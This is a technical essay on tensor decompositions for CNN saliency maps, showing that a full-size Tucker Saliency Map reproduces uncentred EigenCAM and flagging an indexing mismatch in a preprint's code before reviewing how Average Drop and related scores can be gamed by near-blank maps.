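The earlier example of two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, with 3 and 4 in the top row of channel 1 and 2 at the bottom left of channel 2, is already a small tensor. Its channel directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with singular values of 5 and 2. The same goes for the rows. The columns are different. The left column holds the 3 and the 2, the right column holds the 4, and both respond in the top row of channel 1. The SVD therefore mixes them into the patterns (0.66, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.66), with singular values of 5.16 and 1.55. The core is

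```
                  channel direction 1     channel direction 2
row pattern 1       4.98    −0.40            0.00     0.00
row pattern 2       0.00     0.00            1.32     1.50
```

where the two numbers in each pair belong to column patterns 1 and 2. The channel slices have norms of 5 and 2, as they should. The slice for column pattern 1 contains 4.98 and 1.32, which gives 5.16. Multiplying the two column slices entry by entry gives 4.98 × (−0.40) + 1.32 × 1.50, which is zero apart from rounding.

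### What carries over from matrices and what does not

Some properties of the matrix SVD carry over to tensors. De Lathauwer and colleagues show that the mode singular values are unique, and that the singular vectors are unique up to sign if the values within a mode are all different. In each mode, the first singular vector is still the direction that captures the most energy.

Unlike the matrix of singular values in an SVD, the Tucker core is generally not diagonal. The SVD pairs each channel vector with exactly one position vector, and σᵢ gives the strength of the pair. In the small core above, channel directions 1 and 2 each go with both column patterns. A diagonal core, with non-zero entries only where all three indices agree, could have at most two non-zero entries here, but this one has four.

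In general, no choice of directions makes the core diagonal, because a decomposition with a diagonal core has too few degrees of freedom. For a 2,048 × 7 × 7 tensor, a diagonal core has at most seven non-zero entries, each needing one direction in every mode. Seven perpendicular unit vectors with 2,048 entries each have 14,308 degrees of freedom, and the row and column patterns add 21 each. With the seven core entries, the total is 14,357, far short of the 100,352 numbers in the tensor. For a square matrix, the same count equals the number of entries. De Lathauwer and colleagues give the general formula and conclude that the right condition to require is all-orthogonality instead.

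The second loss is that truncating the HOSVD does not guarantee the best fit for a given rank, whereas truncating a matrix's SVD does, by the Eckart–Young theorem. If we keep one direction per mode in the 2 × 2 example, the truncated HOSVD retains only the core entry 4.98, with energy 24.84, so its squared error is 29 − 24.84 = 4.16. Replacing the column pattern (0.66, 0.75) with (0.6, 0.8) raises the retained entry to exactly 5 and lowers the squared error to 4, the minimum.

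The HOSVD did not find this because it computed the column pattern from the whole tensor, including the 2 at the bottom left. The truncation then discarded that entry along with channel 2, but the column pattern was still weighted towards it.

The difference can be small. De Lathauwer and colleagues cut a 3 × 3 × 3 example down to two directions per mode and got an error of 1.0880, compared with 1.0848 for the best approximation of that size. They also prove that the squared error is at most the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values across all three modes. In the 2 × 2 example, this bound is 4 + 4 + 2.41, or about 10.4, well above the actual squared error of 4.16.

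Together, the bound and the Eckart–Young theorem show that truncated HOSVD has at most three times the smallest possible squared error for the chosen numbers of directions. Any approximation with those numbers of directions is also a low-rank approximation of each unfolding, so its squared error is at least as large as the discarded sum for any one mode, and therefore at least a third of the three sums combined. Kolda (2001), in *Orthogonal Tensor Decompositions*, gives a counterexample to two other researchers' proposed extension of the Eckart–Young theorem to tensors.

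### Refining the directions with HOOI

Higher-order orthogonal iteration, or HOOI, tries to repair the approximation by letting the modes take each other into account. As with a matrix, the energy of F splits into the part that the approximation captures, here the energy of the core, and the squared error. The best approximation is therefore the one whose core has the most energy. Finding all three factors at once is hard, but with two of them fixed, an SVD gives the best choice for the third. Kolda and Bader set out the algorithm as follows:

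1. Choose how many directions to keep in each mode, and start from the truncated HOSVD.
2. Multiply F by the transposes of the current row and column factors, which removes everything outside the patterns kept so far. Unfold the result along the channels and use its leading left singular vectors as the new A⁽¹⁾.
3. Update A⁽²⁾ in the same way, using the new A⁽¹⁾ and the current A⁽³⁾.
4. Update A⁽³⁾, using the new A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾.
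5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving or the iterations run out, then compute the core.

In the 2 × 2 example, one round is enough. The channel and row directions stay at (1, 0). When the algorithm reaches the columns, only the top row of channel 1 is left, with values 3 and 4, so the 2 no longer affects the column pattern, which becomes (0.6, 0.8).

No step can lower the energy of the core, so the fit never gets worse. But Kolda and Bader warn that HOOI may not reach the best solution, or even a point where small changes to all the factors together would bring no improvement.

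Bouayed and colleagues chose HOOI because it is known to be more accurate than HOSVD. That advantage applies to truncated decompositions, since a full-size HOSVD already has no error. Their code calls the `tucker` function of TensorLy, a Python library for tensor methods. By default, the function starts from an SVD and runs until the reconstruction error changes by less than 0.0001, or for at most 100 iterations.

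### Why Tucker and not CP

The other well-known way to decompose a tensor is the CP decomposition, short for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC. It writes F, exactly or approximately, as a sum of R terms, each made from one channel pattern, one row pattern and one column pattern:

F ≈ λ₁ a₁∘b₁∘c₁ + λ₂ a₂∘b₂∘c₂ + … + λ_R a_R∘b_R∘c_R

The symbol ∘ means that every entry of the term is the product of the matching entries of the three patterns. Such a term has rank one, and CP is in effect a Tucker decomposition whose core is diagonal. The core can be diagonal because the patterns within a mode don't have to be perpendicular. The 2 × 2 example needs only two terms. One has strength 5 and column pattern (0.6, 0.8), the other has strength 2 and column pattern (1, 0), and these two column patterns are not perpendicular.

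The freedom makes it harder to pick out one leading direction. The energies of the terms need not add up to the energy of the tensor, since two large terms can largely cancel each other. Sorting the terms by λ need not put the channel direction with the most energy first, and changing R can change all the terms.

Bouayed and colleagues say they use Tucker because it provides singular vectors sorted by singular value, whereas CP imposes no such constraints. This seems a good reason, but the sorting comes from the HOSVD conditions, not from the Tucker form itself, which allows the factors to be transformed freely.

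### The Tucker Saliency Map

The Tucker Saliency Map, or TSM, takes its channel weights from A⁽¹⁾:

1. Record the feature map tensor of a convolutional layer. Bouayed and colleagues prefer the last one because each of its positions responds to the widest area of the image.
2. Compute a Tucker decomposition with full-size factors, so that A⁽¹⁾ is C × C.
3. Take the first column of A⁽¹⁾, the one with the largest singular value, as the channel weight vector w.
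4. Add up the weighted channels.
5. Take the absolute value at every position.
6. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

In one line,

TSM = norm(|w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_C F_C|)

where norm subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. The row and column factors and the core do not appear in the formula. They can only affect the map through their influence on w during the decomposition.

For the 2 × 2 example, w = (1, 0), so TSM gives the same map as uncentred EigenCAM, rescaled to 0.75 and 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row.

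Bouayed and colleagues describe the decomposition as the main difference between TSM and EigenCAM, but step 5 also differs. They use the absolute value instead of clipping because a later layer may multiply a negative value by a negative weight, in which case the size of the response matters more than its sign. Using the absolute value also solves the sign problem.

For ReLU features, taking the absolute value does little more than make the map positive, because the uncentred map already has the same sign everywhere. If the features have mixed signs, as in a ConvNeXt, the absolute value can turn a strongly negative region from black to bright.

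### Adding up all the maps

TSM and EigenCAM each use one direction and discard the rest. Bouayed and colleagues extend both in the same way. Their Multivector Tucker Saliency Map (MTSM) makes a map from every channel direction in the Tucker decomposition, and Multivec-EigenCAM does so for every channel singular vector of the flattened matrix. Both then combine the maps with the formula

norm( |M₁| + (σ₂/σ₁)|M₂| + (σ₃/σ₁)|M₃| + … )

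where Mᵢ is the weighted sum of channels for direction i. For MTSM, the σᵢ are the channel mode singular values, which the code computes as the norms of the core slices. The first map has a weight of 1, so the result is the original map plus additions that shrink as σᵢ does. (The formula in the preprint has the wrong index on the feature maps, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

The additions shrink faster than the weights suggest. Mᵢ is itself σᵢ times a map of length 1, so direction i enters the sum with a total strength of σᵢ²/σ₁. A direction with half the first singular value has a quarter of the influence. In the 2 × 2 example, the second map has a 2 at the bottom left and a weight of 2/5. The sum is

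```
3.00   4.00
0.80   0.00
```

and after rescaling, the bottom-left corner has a brightness of 0.2, where TSM had zero.

The method takes absolute values before adding the maps, so the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors cannot make the maps cancel. In the earlier photograph of a dog and a cat, the second map was "dog minus cat". Its absolute value is equally bright on both animals, and so is the combined map. There is therefore no need to decide which component belongs to which animal, but the combined map does not separate them.

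Because the sum includes so many directions, the result resembles a simpler map, the total energy of the channels at each position. By the SVD, that energy is σ₁²v₁² + σ₂²v₂² + …, where vᵢ is the value of the unit-length map i at the position. The multivector map, before rescaling and apart from the constant σ₁, is σ₁²|v₁| + σ₂²|v₂| + …. The two maps use the same weights and differ only in whether they use the squares of the values or their absolute values. Squaring the feature maps and adding them up gives the energy map without any decomposition, so it would be a natural baseline for both multivector methods.

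Bouayed and colleagues claim that in the worst case, a multivector method gives the same result as its single-vector version. The formula guarantees this only when all the later singular values are zero. Otherwise, the additional maps change the saliency map and can brighten the background. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, attributing a slight drop in one network's scores to noise from the later directions.

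### Rows in place of columns

The preprint's appendix gives Python code for TSM, Multivec-EigenCAM and MTSM, but the code for the two Tucker methods, TSM and MTSM, does not match the formulas. TensorLy returns the channel factor as an array with one row per channel and one column per direction, so the weight vector for TSM should be the first column. The code stacks the factors of the images in a batch and then selects `VT[:,0]`, which takes the first row of each image's factor. The MTSM code also loops over rows instead of columns.

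The name `VT` may explain how this happened. PyTorch's SVD function returns the matrix Vᵀ, whose rows are the singular vectors, and the Multivec-EigenCAM code correctly uses the same indexing on it. TensorLy's factor matrices store their vectors as columns instead.

The first row of A⁽¹⁾ holds the first channel's entry in every singular vector. Using this row as the channel weights gives channel k a weight equal to the first channel's entry in singular vector k, although channel k has no connection to singular vector k.

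The dog and cat example, with channels for fur, snout and ears, shows the effect. Rounded to two decimals, the channel factor is

```
          direction 1   direction 2   direction 3
fur          0.82          0.00          0.58
snout        0.41          0.71         −0.58
ears         0.41         −0.71         −0.58
```

The first column gives a value of 1.22 on both animals. The first row gives 0.82 on the dog and 1.39 on the cat. But direction 3 has a singular value of zero, so its sign has no effect on the decomposition. With the opposite sign, the cat's value falls to 0.24 and the dog becomes brighter than the cat.

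For the last layer of ResNet-50, 1,999 of the 2,048 weights in the row would come from directions with a singular value of zero. The feature maps do not determine these weights beyond requiring the columns to be perpendicular, so the weights depend on how the SVD routine fills in the remaining columns. If the experiments used the printed code, the published scores for TSM and MTSM are for the maps this code produces, not the maps defined by the formulas.

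There is also a smaller mismatch. The Multivec-EigenCAM code subtracts each channel's mean over positions before the SVD, like the common library version of EigenCAM, even though the formula has no such step. The TSM and MTSM code leaves the means in. (The MTSM code also takes averages where the formula has sums, but the rescaling at the end removes that difference.)

### The case for the tensor

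Bouayed and colleagues centre their work on the question "Can tensor algebra provide a better estimation of the weight vector?" They answer yes, arguing that flattening disrupts the relationships between neighbouring positions, so an SVD of the resulting matrix estimates the singular vectors and values less accurately and leads to less representative saliency maps. The Tucker decomposition works on the tensor directly and, in their account, preserves the information about neighbourhoods.

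They therefore expect the first Tucker vector to hold more of the variance. To support this, they ran five self-supervised networks on the validation images of Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined, and decomposed every feature map tensor with both Tucker and the SVD. On most of the networks, the first vector's singular-value share (not its share of the energy) was larger with Tucker.

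The same reasoning led them to the multivector methods. When they plotted the first five singular values, the later ones were still sizeable for both decompositions, so a map built from the first vector alone must leave something out. They expected the SVD to leave out more, so they expected additional vectors to improve EigenCAM more than TSM. For one self-supervised ConvNeXt, where the first Tucker vector had a singular-value share of about 30% to 40%, they expected the other vectors to add little.

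They say the Tucker methods need about 2.5 times the processing time of EigenCAM and consider the extra time worthwhile. In the abstract of their journal version, Bouayed and colleagues still credit the Tucker decomposition with "more accurate singular vectors and values", as they do in the abstract for their poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

It is unclear what "accurate" means in this argument. An estimate is accurate when it is close to some true value, but the first singular vector of a matrix is an exact solution, not an estimate. Bouayed and colleagues do not define another weight vector that the SVD should approximate and that Tucker approximates better. Their claim that the two decompositions produce different first vectors can be checked.

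## When Tucker and flattening give the same singular vectors

When all three Tucker factors are full-size, as in the Tucker Saliency Map, the columns of the channel factor A⁽¹⁾ are the channel singular vectors of the flattened matrix, and the singular values also match. EigenCAM uses the first of these vectors as its weights, provided that it does not centre the data. Tucker and flattening give different vectors only when the Tucker decomposition discards some of its row or column patterns and then iterates.

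### The proof

The HOSVD gives the same channel singular vectors as flattening by construction, because it takes A⁽¹⁾ from the SVD of the channel unfolding A, as uncentred EigenCAM does. The row and column SVDs do not affect A⁽¹⁾.

Bouayed and colleagues use HOOI, which starts from the HOSVD but then recomputes each factor from the other two, so the row and column patterns could in principle change the channel directions.

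To update the channels, HOOI multiplies F by the transposed row and column factors and unfolds the result along the channels. By an identity that Kolda and Bader give for unfolded tensors, this produces the matrix AQ, where

Q = A⁽²⁾ ⊗ A⁽³⁾

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Q has one row for each position on the grid and one column for each pair of a row pattern and a column pattern. Each column of Q is therefore a picture on the grid, made by multiplying a row pattern by a column pattern. (Kolda and Bader write the two factors in the opposite order because they number the positions down the columns of the grid.)

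A 7 × 7 grid has 49 positions, and seven row patterns with seven column patterns make 49 pictures, so Q is square. Its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, because Kronecker products multiply factor by factor:

QᵀQ = (A⁽²⁾ᵀA⁽²⁾) ⊗ (A⁽³⁾ᵀA⁽³⁾) = I

For a square matrix, QᵀQ = I implies QQᵀ = I as well. It follows that

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

The left singular vectors of any matrix B are the eigenvectors of BBᵀ, and the squares of its singular values are the eigenvalues. Since (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AAᵀ, A and AQ have the same left singular vectors and the same singular values. The update therefore returns the channel directions that the HOSVD had already found. This holds whatever the square factors A⁽²⁾ and A⁽³⁾ are, so further passes also leave the channel directions unchanged.

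Each channel is a list of 49 numbers, and Q applies the same rotation (possibly with a reflection) to all 2,048 lists. This preserves each list's length and the angle between any two lists. The channel singular vectors depend only on those lengths and angles.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, multiplying by Q turns the channels (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0) into the two slices of the core, (4.98, −0.40, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.32, 1.50). The slices still have lengths 5 and 2 and are still perpendicular, so the first channel direction is (1, 0) both before and after the multiplication.

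Tucker and flattening can still return different vectors, as can two SVD routines run on the same matrix, because the sign of each vector is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, their vectors can be any perpendicular pair in the plane they span, so the pairs returned may also differ. If the first two values are merely close, rounding errors can visibly change the vectors.

The result also extends to the multivector methods. By their formulas, MTSM and Multivec-EigenCAM add up the same maps with the same weights.

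Kolda and Bader note that Tucker1, a variant that fixes two of the three factors as identity matrices, is equivalent to ordinary principal component analysis of the unfolding. In that sense, the flattened SVD is already a Tucker decomposition, one that describes the grid by its individual rows and columns instead of by patterns over them. Changing how the grid is described does not change the channel directions.

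So HOOI cannot make the full-size channel vectors more accurate than the HOSVD does. Minimising the reconstruction error would not be enough to determine u₁ either, because a random rotation in place of A⁽¹⁾, with a matching core, would also reconstruct F exactly. By the Eckart–Young theorem, it would be enough if the decomposition kept only one channel direction and all the row and column patterns.

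### The same steps in TensorLy

Bouayed and colleagues pass TensorLy's `tucker` function the ranks `list(feature_map.shape)`, which are 2,048, 7 and 7 for the last layer of ResNet-50. In the TensorLy file by Kossaifi, the function runs the HOSVD and then HOOI in the textbook way. Before the SVD in each channel update, it multiplies the original tensor by the transposed row and column factors, which is the multiplication by Q. Both spatial factors are 7 × 7 with perpendicular columns, so the proof applies to this code as well as to the textbook algorithm.

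TensorLy's SVD routine, by Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer, computes a full square factor when the caller requests more vectors than the length of the matrix's smaller side. This produces the 1,999 arbitrary columns of A⁽¹⁾. The routine also flips the sign of each column where needed, so that the entry with the largest absolute value is positive. The first singular vector of ReLU features has entries of a single sign, so this rule makes the first column positive and the resulting map cannot turn black. pytorch-grad-cam avoids the same problem by centring.

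The iterations take extra time without changing the result. The stopping test only begins on the third pass, so a full-size run computes at least twelve SVDs, three to start and three per pass, while EigenCAM computes one. Rounding can make the loop run even longer. TensorLy computes the error as the square root of the relative difference between the tensor's energy and the core's energy, so a rounding difference of one part in ten million becomes an apparent error of about 0.0003. In single precision, PyTorch's default, rounding alone can therefore change the computed error by more than the tolerance of 0.0001.

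Anyone with a feature map tensor F, stored as a NumPy array, can check the result in a few lines:

```
C, H, W = F.shape
u = numpy.linalg.svd(F.reshape(C, H * W))[0][:, 0]
core, factors = tucker(F, rank=[C, H, W])
w = factors[0][:, 0]
abs(u @ w)
```

The last line should return 1, up to rounding, unless the first two singular values are equal or nearly equal. The check must use the first column of the factor, because the equality does not hold for the first row, which the preprint's code uses.

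Both methods must also receive the same array. If EigenCAM subtracts the channel means and Tucker doesn't, their first vectors will usually differ, just as those of centred and uncentred EigenCAM do. Subtracting the means from F before the Tucker decomposition would make them match again.

### No extra energy

Since w = ±u₁, the Tucker map has energy σ₁², the same as the uncentred EigenCAM map before rescaling. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no set of k perpendicular channel directions captures more energy than the first k singular vectors of A, so a tensor method that uses several such directions also cannot capture more energy than flattening does with the same number.

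Because of this equivalence, Tucker and flattening would have given identical singular-value shares for every image if applied to the same array. The larger shares that Bouayed and colleagues plot for Tucker must therefore come from something else, such as centring.

### No neighbourhood information

EigenCAM's channel weights do not depend on the order of the 49 positions. Shuffling the positions turns A into AS, where S is a permutation matrix that reorders the columns. S is orthogonal, so ASSᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

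Full-size Tucker behaves the same way. The shuffle changes the row and column patterns, sometimes completely, but the new ones still form a square orthogonal matrix Q′, and the channel update still depends only on AAᵀ. The channel weights are therefore the same for all of the roughly 6 × 10⁶² orderings of the 49 positions, and the saliency map is the old map with its positions shuffled.

In the 2 × 2 example, swapping the top right and bottom right positions moves the 4 to the bottom row:

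| Mode | Singular values before | Singular values after |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| Rows | 5 and 2 | 4.47 and 3 |
| Columns | 5.16 and 1.55 | 4 and 3.61 |

The column patterns also change, from (0.66, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.66) to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The spatial arrangement affects the core and the row and column factors of the Tucker decomposition, but the Tucker Saliency Map uses none of these.

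The order of the columns in an unfolding is a convention. Kolda and Bader take the grid positions column by column, while TensorRSVD's *Mathematical Background*, the documentation of a Python library for very large tensors, takes them row by row. Kolda and Bader remark that the order doesn't matter as long as related calculations use the same one. At full size, the shape of the grid doesn't matter either. Rearranging a 14 × 14 grid as 4 × 49 would leave the channel weights unchanged.

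This weakens the argument that Tucker preserves spatial relationships that flattening disrupts. Flattening hides which positions are neighbours, but full-size Tucker doesn't use that information when it computes the channel weights. Both maps can still show coherent objects because the network's convolutions have already combined neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image. Flattening keeps this spatial information because it is in the values themselves.

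### What truncation changes

The proof requires QQᵀ = I, which fails once HOOI keeps fewer patterns than the grid has rows or columns. With three row patterns and three column patterns, Q has 49 rows but nine columns. The nine pictures are still perpendicular, so QᵀQ = I, but not every map is a weighted sum of them. QQᵀ is then a projection, which keeps the part of a map that is such a sum and removes the rest.

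The channel update then uses AQQᵀAᵀ in place of AAᵀ. This amounts to filtering every channel before computing the SVD. If F_k is the 7 × 7 grid of channel k, the filtered grid is

A⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ᵀ F_k A⁽³⁾A⁽³⁾ᵀ

and the new weight vector is the first channel singular vector of the filtered array. It will generally differ from u₁. When it does, it captures less of the original array's energy than u₁, unless σ₁ and σ₂ are tied.

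Truncation alone does not change the vector. A truncated HOSVD without iteration computes the channel SVD from the whole unfolding and then drops the later singular vectors, so the first is still u₁. Truncating only the channels also leaves u₁ unchanged, even with HOOI, because the row and column factors stay square.

Some implementations use a faster, sequential version of the HOSVD, which compresses the tensor after each SVD before moving on to the next mode. The first channel vector is still u₁ if the channels are processed first, but truncating the rows and columns beforehand removes part of the tensor's energy, so the vector can differ from u₁ even without any iteration.

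### A 2 × 3 × 3 example

A tensor with two channels on a 3 × 3 grid is large enough to show the change:

```
   channel 1          channel 2
   4   0   0          0   0   0
   0   4   0          0   0   0
   0   0   0          0   0   5
```

The channels do not overlap, so the channel singular values are their Euclidean norms, √32 ≈ 5.66 and 5. The flattened SVD and full-size Tucker both put all the weight on channel 1, and the heat map shows two equally bright spots on the diagonal.

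If we keep only one direction in each mode, the truncated HOSVD captures nothing in this example, even though each direction is the best for its own mode. The three rows of the grid are perpendicular to one another and hold a 4, a 4 and a 5, so the leading row pattern is the bottom row alone. Likewise, the leading column pattern is the right-hand column alone. The leading channel direction is channel 1, which is zero in the bottom right corner, so the core is zero.

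HOOI starts here and updates the channels first. Only the bottom row and the right-hand column are left, so each channel is reduced to its bottom-right value, which is 0 for channel 1 and 5 for channel 2. The channel direction therefore becomes (0, 1). The row and column patterns already fit channel 2, so the algorithm stops with a core of 5. This is the best fit with one direction per mode, because channel 1 can give a core of at most 4.

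The heat map now shows the single spot of channel 2 instead of the two spots of channel 1, and its energy has fallen from 32 to 25. The table gives results for different numbers of directions, listed in the order channels, rows, columns.

| Directions kept | Method | First channel direction | Energy of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 (full size) | HOSVD or HOOI | channel 1 | 57 |
| 1, 3, 3 | HOSVD or HOOI | channel 1 | 32 |
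| 1, 1, 1 | truncated HOSVD | channel 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | HOOI | channel 2 | 25 |
| 1, 2, 2 | HOOI | channel 2 | 25 |

In the last row, HOOI fails to find the best fit, which has an energy of 32 because two row patterns and two column patterns are enough to hold both spots of channel 1. It fails because the HOSVD supplies the bottom row and right-hand column as the leading patterns, which leaves only one other pattern in each direction. One pair of patterns can capture at most 16 of channel 1's energy, compared with 25 for channel 2, so HOOI switches to channel 2 at the first update and does not switch back.

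### Rows times columns

Truncated Tucker gave channel 1 less weight because its two spots lie on a diagonal. With one pattern per direction, HOOI scores a map by how well the product of one row profile and one column profile reproduces it. This score is the largest singular value of the map, treated as a 3 × 3 matrix. The flattened SVD scores the same map by its length, which counts all of its singular values. Channel 1 has two singular values of 4, and truncation to one pattern ignores one of them.

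Keeping one pattern per direction loses nothing from a solid rectangle of equal values, such as a horizontal or vertical bar, because the rectangle is exactly one row profile times one column profile. A diagonal streak of n equal values keeps only 1/n of its energy. Truncation would therefore favour a channel that responds to an upright pole over one that responds equally strongly to a pole leaning at 45 degrees, which seems an odd bias for an explanation method. Keeping more patterns reduces this bias but does not remove it.

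Reordering the rows or columns of the grid leaves the score of every map unchanged, so the score carries no neighbourhood information, even though rectangles are compact. If the two 4s of channel 1 were both in the top row, the best single-pattern fit would keep channel 1 with a core of 5.66, whether they were side by side at the top left and top middle or separated by a gap at the top left and top right. In their actual positions, the 4s touch at a corner and the core is 4.

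Truncated Tucker takes into account which positions share a row or a column, but not how far apart they are. On a 7 × 7 grid, for example, equal responses in only the four corners can be written as the product of one column vector and one row vector, while responses at only two diagonally adjacent positions cannot.

In practice, the filter may often act somewhat like a blur, because neighbouring positions in a feature map tend to have similar values, which probably makes the leading row and column patterns smooth. That smoothness would come from the images, not from the algorithm. A method that should depend on adjacency could blur each channel with a small filter before computing the SVD, which would also treat diagonal and upright poles more evenly.

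### Whether truncation is worth the trouble

The best argument for truncating the rows and columns is that it may suppress spatial noise. A fixed filter that keeps three of the seven patterns in each direction would retain on average about 9/49, or 18%, of the energy of independent zero-mean noise, but all the energy of a rectangle that matches the kept patterns. The first vector would therefore depend less on channels with scattered responses and more on channels that respond to a compact object.

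However, the saliency map benefits only through the channel weights. The Tucker Saliency Map multiplies the *original* channels by w, so any noise in the selected channels goes into the map. The weights may not improve much either if the noise is weak and evenly spread. To a first approximation, the error in u₁ comes from the parts of the noise that match the spatial pattern of v₁ or of the maps for any other strong directions, so a truncation that preserves those maps also preserves that noise.

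Building the map from the truncated tensor instead would filter the map itself. The same filter would also work on an EigenCAM map, so this is not an advantage of choosing the channel weights with Tucker.

Any gain from Tucker must be weighed against the need to choose ranks. A 7 × 7 grid allows 49 combinations of row and column ranks, and the first channel vector can change from one combination to the next, as it does in the small example. The matrix SVD requires no such choice, and computing more of its vectors does not change the first. The best attainable fit never gets worse as the ranks grow, so fit alone would always favour full row and column ranks, which give EigenCAM's vector again. Kolda and Bader cite a procedure by Kiers and Der Kinderen that selects ranks from an HOSVD calculation, but it is designed to find a suitable model of the data, which may not give the most informative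 heat map.

Local optima are a second drawback. In the small example with two row and two column patterns, HOOI stopped at an energy of 25, although 32 was possible. With one pattern per direction, starting from channel 1 and the top left corner would leave HOOI stuck there at an energy of 16, although 25 is possible. TensorLy offers random starting points, so a user could run the algorithm several times and keep the best fit. Kolda and Bader also mention a method by Eldén and Savas that needs far fewer iterations than HOOI, but more computation for each one. It converges to a stationary point, where no small adjustment of the factors improves the fit to first order, but this need not be the best solution either. An explanation that depends on the starting point is hard to defend, since the feature maps and the network are the same in every run.

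Nor does truncation save much storage in the late layers. For the 2,048 × 7 × 7 tensor, a Tucker decomposition with five channel directions and three patterns each for rows and columns stores

2,048 × 5 + 7 × 3 + 7 × 3 + 5 × 3 × 3 = 10,327 numbers

A matrix factorisation with five terms stores five channel vectors and five maps, with the singular values absorbed into the maps:

2,048 × 5 + 49 × 5 = 10,485 numbers

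Both methods store about a tenth of the original 100,352 numbers, and Tucker stores 158 fewer than the matrix factorisation, a saving of 1.5%. Almost all of the storage goes to the channel vectors, which both methods need. The matrix factorisation also fits at least as well, because any Tucker approximation with five channel directions unfolds into a matrix of rank at most five, and by the Eckart–Young theorem no such matrix fits better than the factorisation.

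The balance is different in the early layers, which have few channels and many positions. For the 256 × 56 × 56 output of ResNet-50's first group of blocks, Tucker needs 1,661 numbers and the matrix factorisation needs 16,960 at the same ranks. This tenfold saving could matter when storing feature maps for many images, though three patterns across 56 rows would preserve little detail. Saliency maps usually come from the last layer, where the grid is already so small that there is little left to compress.

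## How saliency maps are scored and what the scores reward

Full-size Tucker and uncentred EigenCAM use the same channel weights, but their maps can still get different scores if the methods clip or rescale them differently. Bouayed and colleagues report that Tucker does much better on four scores. Two of these, and to some extent a third, tend to improve when a map simply gets brighter over more of the image.

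### The four scores

Three of the scores enlarge the saliency map to the size of the image, then multiply the image by the map. Pixels where the map is 1 stay the same, pixels where it is 0 disappear, and the rest fade. The network then processes this masked image.

Average Drop and Average Increase come from the 2018 paper by Chattopadhay and colleagues on Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. If a classifier gives the correct class probability p for the full image and o for the masked image, the drop for that image is (p − o)/p, or zero if the probability rose. Average Drop is the mean drop over all images, and lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of images whose probability rose, and higher is better.

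Suppose the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.55 on another. The drops are 25% and 0%, so the Average Drop is 12.5%. The probability rose on one of the two images, so the Average Increase is 50%.

The rise in the second image doesn't offset the fall in the first, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.95 would have counted the same as the rise to 0.55. Because the drop is relative, images that the classifier gets badly wrong can have a lot of influence. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 is a 90% drop, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is a 44% drop.

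The other two scores don't need a classifier. The embedding error, which Bouayed and colleagues call the mean squared error, is the squared distance between the network's encodings of the full image and the masked image, averaged over images. If the map kept everything the network encodes, the two encodings should be the same, so lower is better. For the mean intersection over union, or mIoU, they threshold the map to get a black-and-white mask and compare it with a human annotator's outline of the objects. The score for one image is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one covers.

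Average Drop and Average Increase are sensitive to details of the set-up. Bouayed and colleagues report an Average Drop of 17.58% and an Average Increase of 40.32% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, report 66.42% and 5.92% for the same method, architecture and images. The masking may explain part of this. Setting raw pixels to zero makes them black, but setting them to zero after subtracting the dataset's mean gives them an average colour, which probably disturbs the network less. Readers need to know such details to compare scores from different papers.

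### Maps that hide almost nothing

A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged. Its Average Drop and embedding error are both zero, which are perfect scores, although it does not show which parts of the image matter. Its Average Increase is also zero, the worst possible score, because no probability rises.

Changing a single corner is enough to repair the Average Increase. Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. They compared it with real methods on the ImageNet validation set (all figures in per cent):

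| Network and score | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Average Drop | 0.15 | 66.42 | 26.13 |
| ResNet-50, Average Drop | 0.38 | 32.99 | 8.61 |
| VGG-16, Average Increase | 45.51 | 5.92 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-50, Average Increase | 47.54 | 24.27 | 46.00 |

Fake-CAM has the best score in every row. Its Average Increase is close to 50% because a tiny change to an image raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. An Average Increase in the forties is therefore weak evidence that a map removed distracting background, since a map that barely changes the image would be expected to score about the same.

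Fake-CAM beats the real methods on Average Drop for all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. They claim the same for Average Increase, but on ResNet-101 Score-CAM reaches 47.93%, against 43.98% for Fake-CAM, and on ResNeXt-101 both Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are ahead of it. Average Increase is still a flawed score, since a useless method comes close to the best real one.

They also computed two older scores, insertion and deletion. Deletion removes pixels from the image, the most important first, and tracks how fast the class probability falls. Insertion adds them in the same order and tracks how fast it rises. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and a constant map like Fake-CAM has no useful order, so Fake-CAM has the worst deletion score on all six networks. On VGG-16 it scores 32.87, while the real methods score between 8.82 and 11.59 (lower is better). On insertion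 it beats three of the five real methods on VGG-16 and none on ResNet-50. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) lists both among the scores that Poppi and colleagues showed to be easy to manipulate, but their results don't support this for deletion.

### Penalising coverage

The remedy that Poppi and colleagues propose is to combine Average Drop with two more scores:

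- **Coherency** is the correlation between the original map and the map that the same method gives for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Masking out unimportant pixels should leave the map unchanged.
- **Complexity** is the sum of the map's absolute values, scaled so that Fake-CAM gets 100%. It works as a measure of average brightness, and lower is better.

They take the harmonic mean of the three and call it ADCC:

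ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

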